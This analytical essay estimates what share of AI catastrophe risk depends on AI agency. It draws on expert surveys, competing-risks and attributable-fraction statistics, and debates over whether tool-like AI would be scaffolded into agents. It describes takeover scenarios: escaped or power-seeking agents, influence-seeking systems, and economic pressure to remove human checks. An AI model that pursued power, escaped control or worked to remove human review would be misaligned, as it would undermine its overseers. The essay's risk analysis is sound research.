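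Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI taking control of the future. In one, a single hostile system rapidly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, many systems accidentally learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the third, which comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of the ones people care about, so people permanently lose some of their influence. The other two scenarios are deliberate misuse and a war that AI makes worse.

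The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios 50% in total. The median for each of them separately was only 10–12.5%. Medians don't add up in the way that averages do, and here the gap arises because respondents who took takeover seriously often favoured different versions of it. The averages were 15–18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". If each named scenario gets 15%, the six averages sum to 100%, and the share then depends on what counts as needing an agent:

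| Scenarios that count as needing AI agency | Share of the catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| The hostile system and the influence-seeking systems | 30% |
| Those two and the easy-to-measure goals | 45% |
| Those three and everything under "other" | 70% |

Christiano's scenario is hard to classify because either the AI systems or the people using them could be pursuing the measure. Reclassifying it changes the share of risk tied to AI agency by 15 percentage points, even if nobody's view of the future changes. The classification of the "Other" category makes an even larger difference, and many of the scenarios that respondents had in mind there had no public write-up.

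Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averages obscure. For every scenario, at least one person gave it 70% or more, so ruling out agency would have removed most of some respondents' estimates and very little of others'. Respondents weren't confident in their answers either, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). Because the question assumes that a catastrophe has already happened, the answers don't show whether war or misuse would become more likely in a world without agents. Nobody can therefore simply subtract the share tied to agency from the total risk.

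### Smaller catastrophes need fewer agents

A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can change their answers. It covered 24 risks and surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. For the risks within their expertise, the experts estimated how likely each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, was by 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

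The item closest to AI agency is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The experts gave it a 9% chance of catastrophic harm with precautions, 8 points lower than under business as usual, which implies about 17% without precautions. They gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks 21% under business as usual and 12% with precautions. Saeri and colleagues define that item as people using AI as a tool, so it doesn't require AI agency. Neither does the concentration of power in the hands of whoever owns the AI, which the experts put at 18% under business as usual and 11% with precautions.

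These estimates can't be read as shares of one total. Even with precautions, each of the 24 risks has at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which adds up to at least 120%. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both weapons and "dangerous capabilities". The "dangerous capabilities" item, the likeliest of the five most severe risks at 21.5%, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunction. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. The item about AI's own goals also covers more than agency. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines it to include any AI that acts against ethical standards or its users' goals, which a badly designed system could do without pursuing any goal.

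Still, these experts clearly did not think that catastrophe depends mainly on AI with its own goals. Their view is easier to understand given that they counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic harm. Many events short of an AI takeover could cause losses that large. Hurricane Katrina, by Carlsmith's figures, cost about $160 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave similar answers about smaller disasters in its ninth survey, conducted in May and June 2026 and reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical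 infrastructure, followed by military systems. An AI agent could carry out a cyberattack, as the Hugging Face incident showed, but most of these causes don't require an agent.

The share of risk that depends on AI agency probably rises with the size of the catastrophe. A faulty program can black out a region, but it is harder to see how one would kill everybody, and Grace's remark about extinction reflects the same thought. A forecaster's estimate of this share is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the size of the disaster.

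### AI as an assistant and AI as a rival

The same survey contains the closest thing to a measured comparison between worlds with and without AI agents. For each of two scenarios, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

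The median expert put the probability of catastrophe in the slow scenario at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For the rapid scenario, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Both sets of estimates come from the same panel and use the same definition of catastrophe. Agency does not necessarily account for the 8-point difference by 2100, even though the assistant in the slow scenario sounds much like a tool.

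However, AI is also much weaker in the slow scenario, and weaker AI is less dangerous in every way. An assistant that helps with routine laboratory work is less useful to a terrorist than one that outperforms the best virologists. Some of the 8-point drop from 10% to 2% must therefore reflect the absence of misuse and accidents that only very capable systems make possible, whether or not those systems are agents. The drop overstates the effect of agency by that amount.

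Other features of the question have the opposite effect. An AI agent can serve as an "assistant", as agents that write software already do. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, so a forecaster who imagines slow progress until then could still imagine powerful agents in 2060, and the 2% by 2100 would include the danger from them. This second problem mostly doesn't affect the 2030 figures, where the risk is about twelve times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. The published medians don't reveal the net effect of these distortions.

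The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, the share attributed to AI was roughly 30%. Experts who attributed more to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated pandemics or wars as separate risks even if AI is widespread. If a non-agentic system helped someone start a pandemic, some forecasters would call that an AI catastrophe and others would not, so the AI estimate could exclude part of the risk even though that risk still exists.

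### A question that would measure it

None of the figures above is a probability of catastrophe given highly capable AI without agency, but the Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for writing conditional questions like this. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each of them which earlier events would substantially change their estimate, and turned the answers into 75 questions that a neutral judge could settle.

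Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate the value of information, which depends on how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate of extinction risk. An event that would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

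One of the 75 questions, closely related to agency, is whether by 2050 developers will have had to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, because it was seeking power, for instance by hacking or taking control of money or weapons. Such an event would be strong evidence of behavioural agency. Its absence wouldn't show that AI lacked agency, because the agents might have behaved well or nobody might have noticed them seeking power.

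A better question would vary agency and hold capability fixed. Forecasters could imagine that in 2040 AI systems beat the best human experts on tests that need a single answer, such as designing a molecule or finding a flaw in a program. In one version, independent testers find that the systems can carry a task through for weeks and recover when the testers take away a tool or change the circumstances. In the other, no system can do this at any point this century, even inside the best available scaffold. For each version, forecasters would estimate the chance that by 2100 more than 10% of people die within a five-year period, both from AI and from any cause. They would then divide the AI estimate among misuse, accidents and structural failure.

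Single-answer tests are necessary because some abilities may require planning. It is hard to imagine a system that runs a war better than any general but can't follow a plan. The wording given to forecasters should also explain why agency is absent. If they imagine that governments have banned agents, they may assume those governments would also be strict about bioweapons, which would lower their estimates for reasons unrelated to agency. A technical limit that nobody has overcome would be a cleaner explanation.

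The answers would show where the probability goes. The forecaster who starts at 10%, with 6 points for escaped agents, might say 4% for the version without agency, which would remove all 6 points. An answer of 7% would mean that half of those points had moved to other causes, and the forecaster's breakdown by misuse, accidents and structural failure would show which ones.

A simple measure of the value of information, the average amount that an answer moves the estimate, gives the same result. In the example of 1,000 futures, 200 have no agents. If the other catastrophes are spread evenly across the futures, learning that there will be no agents moves the estimate from 10% to 4%, and learning that there will be agents moves it to 11.5%. The average movement is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4 percentage points. In the uneven case, the estimate stays at 10% either way, so the average movement is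 zero. A forecaster who thinks that agency is nearly irrelevant to the total risk should therefore see almost no value in learning whether there will be agents.

The score could also be low because forecasters doubt that AI agency will stay absent until 2100. McCaslin and colleagues asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, and now that companies sell AI agents, many forecasters would put the chance of this one below 10%. The score would then be low even for someone whose risk estimate would fall sharply without agents. The two conditional estimates therefore matter more than the score for judging how much risk forecasters tie to agency.

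### Whether such probabilities have a sound basis

Critics object that nobody can put a meaningful number on an event with no precedent. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of other houses, but there is no comparable set of civilisations that built advanced AI. In a discussion at the newsletter AI Snake Oil, a reader named Aryeh Englander accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and lack good reference classes, but replies that someone who thinks the risk is impossible to estimate can't also be confident that it is small.

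Another reader, Malcolm Sharpe, raises a more awkward problem for conditional forecasts, which is that AI risk has no baseline that excludes precautions. Forecasters can estimate the danger from asteroids while ignoring anything people might do to deflect them. But companies make AI systems more controllable as an ordinary part of making them useful, so a forecast that leaves this out describes a world that could not exist. Forecasts about non-agentic AI face the same difficulty, because the danger depends on how people use it and guard against it, and each forecaster has to imagine that for themselves. Saeri and colleagues admit that their experts may have imagined quite different policies when they considered practical precautions.

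The forecasters are cautious about their own numbers. Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he put low and high values into his six premises, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the Delphi study, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the experts were identifying what deserves attention now, not what will definitely happen. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project distrusted any prediction that relied on a long chain of theoretical steps. After eight weeks of argument, their estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

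These serious weaknesses limit what the figures can be used for. A fall from 10% to 4% is smaller than the swing Carlsmith reports in his central estimate, so comparing different people, or the same person on different days, would probably not reveal it. Asking one person both versions of the question at one sitting should work better, because any gloom that day will affect both answers. The difference between the answers would then show what the person believes about agency, although both could still be badly wrong.

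## When should an estimate fall in proportion to the share tied to agency?

Few forecasters have answered both versions of that question. Most have, at best, a total probability and a rough idea of how much of it needs AI agents, and the natural step is to subtract one from the other. If P is the total and s is the agency-dependent share, subtraction gives

P′ = (1 − s)P,

where P′ is the probability of catastrophe given no agency. This is the proportional rule. For the forecaster with P = 10% and s = 0.6, it gives 4%.

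The true answer may be higher or lower, and the returned fraction r measures the gap:

r = [P′ − (1 − s)P] / (sP).

The denominator is the agency-dependent probability, which is 6 points here, and the numerator is P′ minus the rule's answer. For this forecaster, r is 0 if P′ is 4%, 0.5 if it is 7% and 1 if it is 10%. It can also be negative, if other catastrophes become rarer without agents too, or above 1, if a world without agents is more dangerous than the mixture of worlds the forecaster had in mind.

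### Two meanings of a share

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they work out how much of a disease is due to smoking or obesity. The public health researcher Beverly Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines the attributable fraction as

AF = [P(D) − P(D | not exposed)] / P(D),

where P(D) is the whole population's risk of the disease and P(D | not exposed) is the risk among people without the exposure, such as non-smokers. Rearranging this gives P(D | not exposed) = (1 − AF) × P(D), which is the proportional rule again. If s were an attributable fraction, the rule would be true by definition. But to calculate s that way, the forecaster would already need to know P′, which is the number the rule is supposed to supply.

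Forecasters instead get s by imagining the ways a catastrophe could happen, sorting them by cause, and adding up the ones that involve agents. The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers asked for shares in this form. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, distinguishes a causal framework for the question "what if?" from one for the question "why does it happen?" Sorting by cause addresses the second question and P′ addresses the first, so the proportional rule works only when the two answers agree.

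### When one catastrophe comes first

If escaped agents destroy civilisation in 2050, the forecaster counts that future under agents, but without agents an engineered virus might have destroyed civilisation in 2070 instead. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) traces it to Bernoulli's attempt in 1760 to separate the risk of dying from smallpox from the risk of dying from other causes.

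The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the two routes to catastrophe are independent and each has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year, if none has happened yet, never changes. A route's standalone risk is the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by the deadline if it were the only route. Suppose this is 8% for agents and 4% for everything else. The world avoids catastrophe only if neither route causes one, so the total risk is 1 − (0.92 × 0.96), or 11.7%.

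The agents' share of that total is their hazard divided by the combined hazard. The hazards are −ln 0.92 = 0.0834 and −ln 0.96 = 0.0408, which makes s about 0.67. The proportional rule then gives 3.8%, while the true risk without agents is 4%. The gap is much wider when both risks are high:

| Agents alone | Other causes alone | Total | s | Proportional rule | True P′ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
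| 8% | 4% | 11.7% | 0.67 | 3.8% | 4% | 0.02 |
| 60% | 30% | 72% | 0.72 | 20% | 30% | 0.19 |

The rule goes wrong because it treats every future saved from agents as safe. If the only complication is that one catastrophe can pre-empt another, r is the share of those futures in which another catastrophe happens before the deadline. That share is about one in fifty in the first row and nearly one in five in the second. Carlsmith could ignore this error at his estimate of 5%, but Soares, whose estimate is above 77%, could not if he also thought the other risks were high.

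People seem to handle this kind of arithmetic badly. In an experiment by Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, participants divided a fixed budget among several independent existential risks and spread it too evenly. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% makes it only 3.2%. In a discussion of the study, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%.

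Human mortality is the extreme case, since the total risk is 100%. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, calculated that curing cancer completely would at first cut American deaths by nearly 18%. But it would lengthen the average man's life by only about 2.3 years, or 3%, because the people saved would soon reach the ages at which heart disease is common. The gain from eliminating any cause of death depends on how much longer the people saved live before dying of something else.

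Both the size of the risk and the forecast's deadline therefore matter. With constant hazards and no deadline, some catastrophe would eventually happen with or without agents, and r would be 1. The proportional rule is more accurate for a 2040 forecast than for a 2200 forecast because there is much less time for a second catastrophe.

### What a list of causes cannot show

All of this assumes the risks are independent, which Keyfitz doubted even for diseases. He thought people saved from cancer would be more susceptible than average to heart disease and other illnesses. He also pointed out that if cancer and heart disease are just different ways in which ageing cells fail, curing one may make little difference.

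The futures in which agents escape may be the ones with careless companies and weak governments, which would also expose them to misuse and accidents. If a third of the futures that make up the 6 points would have another catastrophe instead, 2 points are added back and P′ is 6%. If the risks are independent, P′ is only about 4.1%.

No list of causes can show which of these is right. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved this for laboratory animals that could die of several diseases. Each animal has a potential survival time for each disease, the age at which it would die if that disease were the only danger. An experimenter sees only the shortest of these times and the disease that caused the death. Tsiatis showed that infinitely many patterns of dependence between the diseases would produce exactly the same record of ages and causes.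 There is always one pattern in which the diseases are independent, so the good fit of a model that assumes independence is no evidence that the diseases are independent.

His example has two diseases and makes the chance of outliving both potential times

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂),

where δ sets how strongly the diseases depend on each other. If the first disease were the only danger, 61% of the animals would still be alive at age 5, whatever the value of δ. But with δ at 0.1, an analyst who had perfect data and assumed independence would calculate 17%. The analyst would do every step correctly and still get the risk badly wrong.

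Assuming independence exaggerates the danger in that example, but understates it in one that Lindqvist gives. If the observed hazards are constant, and the hazard that remains after removing one cause is also constant, independence gives the lowest remaining risk that fits the data. The forecaster's P′ could then be anything from 4.1% to just under 10%. Without such assumptions, the range is slightly wider. In *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions*, Peterson (1976) proved limits that put P′ between (1 − s)P and P, which here are 4% and 10%. Pre-emption can therefore produce any value of r from 0 to 1, but not a negative one.

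Survey shares resemble the experimenter's record but contain even less information, because they usually omit timing. Even if every respondent had divided the risk among its causes perfectly, the shares would not determine what would happen in a world without agents. The analogy is limited, though, because a researcher can ask forecasters directly about that world, whereas nobody can observe when an animal that died of one disease would have died of another.

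*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) offers a partial way around Tsiatis's result. It shows under what conditions extra explanatory variables make it possible to recover the separate risks. A rough equivalent would be to ask forecasters for their shares under different conditions, such as strict and lax controls on laboratory equipment, and see which risks they expect to rise and fall together.

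### When one catastrophe has two causes

The proportional rule also requires putting each catastrophe in the right category, which is difficult when a catastrophe has more than one cause. Suppose that 4 of the forecaster's 10 points require agents but not misuse, 3 require both, and 3 require misuse but not agents. Agency is then necessary for 70% of the risk and misuse for 60%. These shares add up to 130% because the points that require both count toward each share. Beverly Levine explains that attributable fractions for separate causes usually add up to more than 100%, because a heart attack may be attributable to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol if preventing either would have prevented it.

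In this example, ruling out agency removes 7 points and leaves 3%. A forecaster whose shares must add up to 100% can count the 3 joint points only once. If they are counted under misuse, s appears to be 0.4 and the proportional rule gives 6%, twice the true figure.

This could easily happen with existing classifications. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies risks partly by whether they come from humans, AI, or both, and puts chemical, biological and nuclear weapons under humans. An attack by a terrorist whose AI agent found the suppliers and ran the experiments would presumably go under humans too, even if it would have been impossible without the agent.

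A better method is to give each combination of causes its own category. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this for diseases with "causal pie weights", which add up to 100%. The forecaster's weights would be 40% for agents only, 30% for agents with misuse and 30% for misuse only. The agency-dependent share is the sum of the first two, or 70%.

A catastrophe can also involve agents even though it would have happened without them. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) distinguishes between etiologic and excess cases of a disease. In an etiologic case, the exposure helped cause the disease when it occurred. In an excess case, the person would not have developed the disease by the end of the study without the exposure. Every excess case is etiologic, but some etiologic cases are not excess, because another cause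 would have produced the disease a little later.

Suppose that in 2 of the 3 joint points, the criminals use agents because they are convenient and would have managed without them. Agents then help cause 7 points of the probability of catastrophe, but ruling them out removes only 5, so P′ is 5%. A forecaster who reduced the estimate by agents' 70% share would expect 3%. Forecasters should therefore ask whether each imagined catastrophe would still have happened by the deadline without agents, which is harder to judge than whether an agent took part.

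Gatto and Campbell also show why such backup causes may be common. In one of their examples, an exposed person needs three further components to complete two separate causes of a disease. If 40% of people have each component, independently of the others, 6.4% have all three. But if the two causes share a component, a person needs only two, and 16% have both. Poor security at a company could be a shared component of this kind, because it might let the company's own agents escape and also let criminals steal its models.

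The share also depends on how agency is defined. Beverly Levine points out that a researcher could count being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer and report an attributable fraction of 100%. Similarly, a forecaster who counts every planning program as an agent will get a very high value of s. But ruling out agency would then mean ruling out route-finders and chess engines, and a world without them would differ from ours in many ways that have little to do with escaped agents.

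### Averaging over worlds with and without agents

P is an average over worlds with and without AI agents, although so far it has looked like the risk in a world with them. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of AI agents, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 12% with them and 2% without. Then P is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%.

Suppose also that 8 of the 12 points depend on agency. Those 8 points apply in only 80% of worlds, so they contribute 6.4 points to the average, and s is 0.64. The proportional rule gives 3.6%. But the forecaster has already put the risk without agents at 2%, so r is (2 − 3.6)/6.4 = −0.25.

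This forecaster thinks that misuse, accidents and structural failure together carry a 4% risk in worlds with agents and a 2% risk in worlds without them. The rule keeps them at their average across both kinds of world, which is 3.6%, although only one kind is left. In general, let A be the agency-dependent risk in worlds with agents, B the risk from other causes in those worlds, and C the risk in worlds without agents. Then

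r = (C − B) / A.

Here r is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25. The proportional rule is exactly right when B and C are equal, that is, when everything else is as dangerous without agents as with them. The formula also applies to the earlier example of 1,000 futures. In its uneven case, A is 7.5%, B is 2.5% and C is 10%, so r is 1.

This formula does not include the chance that agents exist, so two forecasters can agree on r even if their total estimates are very different. If the forecaster above had given agents a 20% chance instead of 80%, P would have been 4% instead of 10%. Ruling out agency would still lower the estimate to 2%, and r would still be −0.25, but the fall would be only 2 points because the lower chance of agents had already made most of the adjustment.

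Carlsmith's 5% estimate already includes this kind of adjustment, because it allows for a 48% chance that people will lack either the means or a strong incentive to build the systems he worries about. If they have both, his numbers imply a risk of about 10%. Learning that such systems will never exist would therefore remove 5 points from his estimate, not 10.

### Learning that there are no agents, or preventing them

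The 3.6% in that example is the correct estimate for a different case, in which governments stop anyone from building agents and somehow change nothing else. The risk then falls from 12% to 4% in the 80% of worlds that would have had agents and stays at 2% in the rest. The average is 3.6%, which matches the proportional rule. The same forecaster should therefore give 2% on learning that there will be no agents and 3.6% on learning of such a ban.

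Discovering that AI is incapable of agency differs from banning agency because the discovery can be evidence about other things. A visitor who learns that a town has no ski shop can guess that it gets little snow, but closing a ski shop would not reduce the snowfall. If AI turned out to be incapable of agency, the forecaster might conclude that it was also less capable in general, and so less useful to a terrorist or less tempting to put in charge of a power grid. A ban on agency would give the forecaster no reason to conclude this.

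Whether lack of agency is evidence of low capability depends on whether a system can be highly capable without being agentic. Soares doubts that it can. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he imagines training a model to predict the positions of all the atoms in a protein. Most of the work would go into predicting atoms in the middle of the molecule, but an engineer who wanted to build something from proteins would need to know about the few atoms where the reaction happens. To design things that work, a system has to concentrate on what affects the result, and Soares counts that as planning in pursuit of an objective.

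Carlsmith is sympathetic but replies that such planning could be too narrow to be dangerous. Squirrels hide nuts for the winter without working out what else would help them survive it, and the StarCraft program AlphaStar carries out clever plans that would not transfer to anything outside the game. Soares accepts that if people could design advanced technology with systems like that, doing so should become the top priority, but he does not expect it to be possible.

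If Soares is right, AI that durably lacks agency will also be unable to design new weapons for anyone, which makes C lower than B and r negative. If very capable systems can remain as narrow as Carlsmith suggests, a lack of agency is weaker evidence of limited capability, and r is closer to zero. Neither offers a measurement, and their disagreement depends partly on Soares's broad definition of planning. A system could meet that definition by concentrating on the atoms that matter, yet lack behavioural agency because it would do nothing when someone removed its tools.

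How far the estimate should fall also depends on how people prevent agency. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* defines the effect of removing risk factors using an imagined world where people had "somehow intervened" on them. Beverly Levine objects to leaving the intervention unspecified. If everyone in the United States stopped being obese, the effect on deaths would depend on whether they had changed their diets, had liposuction or lived through a disaster. She argues that an attributable fraction means little as a measure of what could be prevented unless someone can name an intervention that would remove the excess risk and change nothing else.

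Each way of preventing AI agency would also change other things. A treaty might bring inspectors who also watched for bioweapons. Companies that gave up agents because customers disliked them might sell the same models as tools. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories would also get rid of agents. A forecaster who comes to believe, from philosophy or experiments, that AI cannot be an agent is not choosing between these policies, so the relevant figure is the 2%.

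### Chains of conditions and separate routes

A forecaster can apply the right formula to the wrong numbers, and people have long disagreed about how to arrive at those numbers. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the two positions. In a conjunctive model, such as Carlsmith's, catastrophe happens only if several conditions all hold. In a disjunctive model, such as Soares's, any one of several conditions can cause it.

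Soares argues that conjunctive models give answers that are much too low. People want to sound uncertain about each step, so they tend to choose probabilities near one half. This pushes the answer toward 1 in 8, or 12.5%, with three steps and 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, with six, whatever the subject. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy. He also thinks the probabilities should rise for later steps, because if the first few steps happen, they probably have a common cause. When he tested himself, he got 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

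Carlsmith replies that some claims are conjunctive. Being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery, requires several separate events, so multiplying probabilities is the right way to estimate the chance. He thinks a good argument should have as many steps as the subject requires, and that any force linking the steps should itself be a premise. He also doubts that his six premises leave out more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

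Soares's remedy is to write survival as a chain too. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities of these conditions are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares uses this kind of reasoning in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) to put the probability of ruin above 90%. But Carlsmith points out that humanity might survive without all three conditions, for instance if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. Lifland worries that Carlsmith's steps make it easy to forget how many developers could each build a dangerous system. These criticisms show that the estimate depends on how the argument is divided into steps, but not which division is correct.

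For a forecaster who rules out agency, this dispute matters less than it might seem. Suppose the forecaster would, on reflection, put the risk from agents at 20 percentage points, but a six-step argument lowers it to 6. With 4 points for everything else, the total falls from 24% to 10% and s falls from 0.83 to 0.6. The proportional rule gives 4% in both cases, so a mistake about the risk from agents affects only the size of the drop.

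An error in the estimated probability of catastrophe from other causes carries over directly into the final estimate. For misuse, the forecaster needs the probability that at least one attacker succeeds, and there may be many attackers. Each must want to cause a catastrophe, get a suitable model, obtain materials, make a weapon and spread it. If each of these five steps has a probability of one half, multiplying them gives about 3%, but that is the probability for a single attacker.

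A disjunctive argument can also depend on agency, so a model can contain many routes to catastrophe and still lose nearly all of them if AI agency is ruled out. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI could quickly outperform people at science because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. That makes one premise of the argument more likely but doesn't add a route to catastrophe that works without agents. Soares's figure of more than 90% also excludes misuse.

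The common cause behind the steps could still affect r. Carlsmith suggests three candidates: very rapid or concentrated AI progress, general incompetence in how civilisation responds, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, is right about things in general. If incompetence makes the steps toward an agent catastrophe tend to happen together, it would probably also make people worse at preventing bioweapons and at noticing unreliable software in vital systems. The futures that agents would have destroyed would then be in unusual danger from other causes, even without agents. A forecaster who accepts this part of Soares's argument should therefore expect more of the agency-dependent probability to return than if the risks were independent.

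## Would non-agentic systems be turned into agents?

The calculations so far assume that there will be no agents. But a forecaster may be convinced only that AI models lack behavioural agency by themselves. If someone can turn a model that only answers questions into a system that acts, some of the 6 points for escaped agents could return.

### How a scaffold turns predictions into actions

Suppose someone wants to use a language model to book a restaurant table for six on Friday, but the model has only learned to continue text and cannot search the web or send email. A programmer writes a short program, the scaffold, which begins a document with the goal, a list of tools (web search and email) and a format for requesting them. The scaffold gives this document to the model as its prompt, and the model predicts how it would continue. A likely continuation is a request to search for nearby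 restaurants. The scaffold detects the request, runs the search, adds the results to the document and sends the document back to the model. A likely continuation is now a request to email the first restaurant on the list.

If that restaurant replies that it is full, the scaffold adds the reply to the document. A document about someone who wants a table and has just been turned down will probably continue with an email to another restaurant. If the email tool breaks, the scaffold adds an error message, and the model may next predict a search for an online booking form. The loop stops when the model writes that it has a booking, or when the loop reaches a limit the programmer set.

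In symbols, let hₜ be the document after t rounds, M the model and E the tools. Each round then has three steps:

aₜ = M(hₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + oₜ,

where aₜ is the action the model proposes, oₜ is the result, and the plus signs mean adding text to the end of the document. M is the same in every round and remembers nothing between them. The goal sits in h₀, and the rest of the document serves as memory. Someone who tested M alone would find a text predictor. The whole loop, however, steers toward a booking and gets around obstacles on the way, so it has behavioural agency on a small scale.

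ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes a scientific version called Albert. Its "explorer" uses laboratory tools to gather first observations. Its "theorist" reads the notes so far and proposes several hypotheses, each with an experiment to test it. Its "director" then picks the most useful hypothesis to test next or ends the run. A full log of the run and a separate knowledge base serve as the memory.

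### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result and reports it to a person, whereas an agent also carries out the action. Since most software keeps the calculation separate from the action, Karnofsky thought programmers could leave out the action, and he expected even very general AI to be a tool by default.

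He distinguished this from an "oracle", which he took to mean an agent locked in a box and made to answer questions. A tool in his sense wants nothing, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

But the same distinction suggests that conversion might be easy, because a programmer only has to replace "report the action" with "carry out the action". Karnofsky considered the objection that people would do this to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theories of safe AI, and that the right response was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good reply to the institute, but it makes the safety of tools depend on that security. He also suggested letting a tool collect data more freely over time by skipping particular steps of human review once they had proved reliable, but each skipped step would move the tool a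 little closer to being an agent.

A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's full critique, described turning tools into agents in ordinary work. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without the agents making a mess took long experience and many errors, and the agents still caused surprises. These were small programs doing jobs the administrator already understood, so the example is better evidence that people want to turn tools into agents than that the results would be dangerous.

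Eliezer Yudkowsky responded in the same discussion that an AI with badly specified mathematics would go wrong in much the same way whether its designers called it a tool or an agent, though he did not deny that the two might differ somewhat in safety. In a longer reply that year, he pointed out that most software already acts without its user's approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. He also doubted that people could check the advice of a very capable tool. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they might have no way to confirm for themselves that the protein would fold as described.

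The memory and fuel examples involve no planning, so they show only that people are happy to delegate routine actions. The point about checking is more relevant to whether non-agentic systems would be turned into agents, because a reviewer who can't evaluate a plan delays it without making it much safer, and this gives an organisation a reason to remove the reviewer.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool might recommend being turned into an agent. Someone might ask it for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources, so if it would be very effective as an agent, the best plan may be to run it as one. Google Maps never suggests this because it considers only roads. The argument therefore applies to tools that plan over every kind of resource, and a person would still have to follow the advice.

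### Gwern's two arguments and Drexler's alternative

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern, makes the fullest case that tools will lose out to agents. It gives an economic argument and an argument about intelligence.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If people account for a fraction h of the time a job takes, and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the whole job becomes

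1 / [h + (1 − h)/s]

times as fast. For example, suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which a person spends checking the work. If AI cuts the other nine hours to six minutes, the job takes 1.1 hours, and the checking takes up 91% of it. However fast the AI becomes, the job can never be more than ten times as fast while the checking remains. Removing the check would make it 100 times as fast. The incentive to remove people therefore grows as the AI improves.

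Gwern argues that human checking can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, people at first contributed a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, were deciding more of the games. But in chess, people can quickly find out whether removing the human was wise. A company that lets an AI manage its security may not find out for years, and might keep a person involved for that reason.

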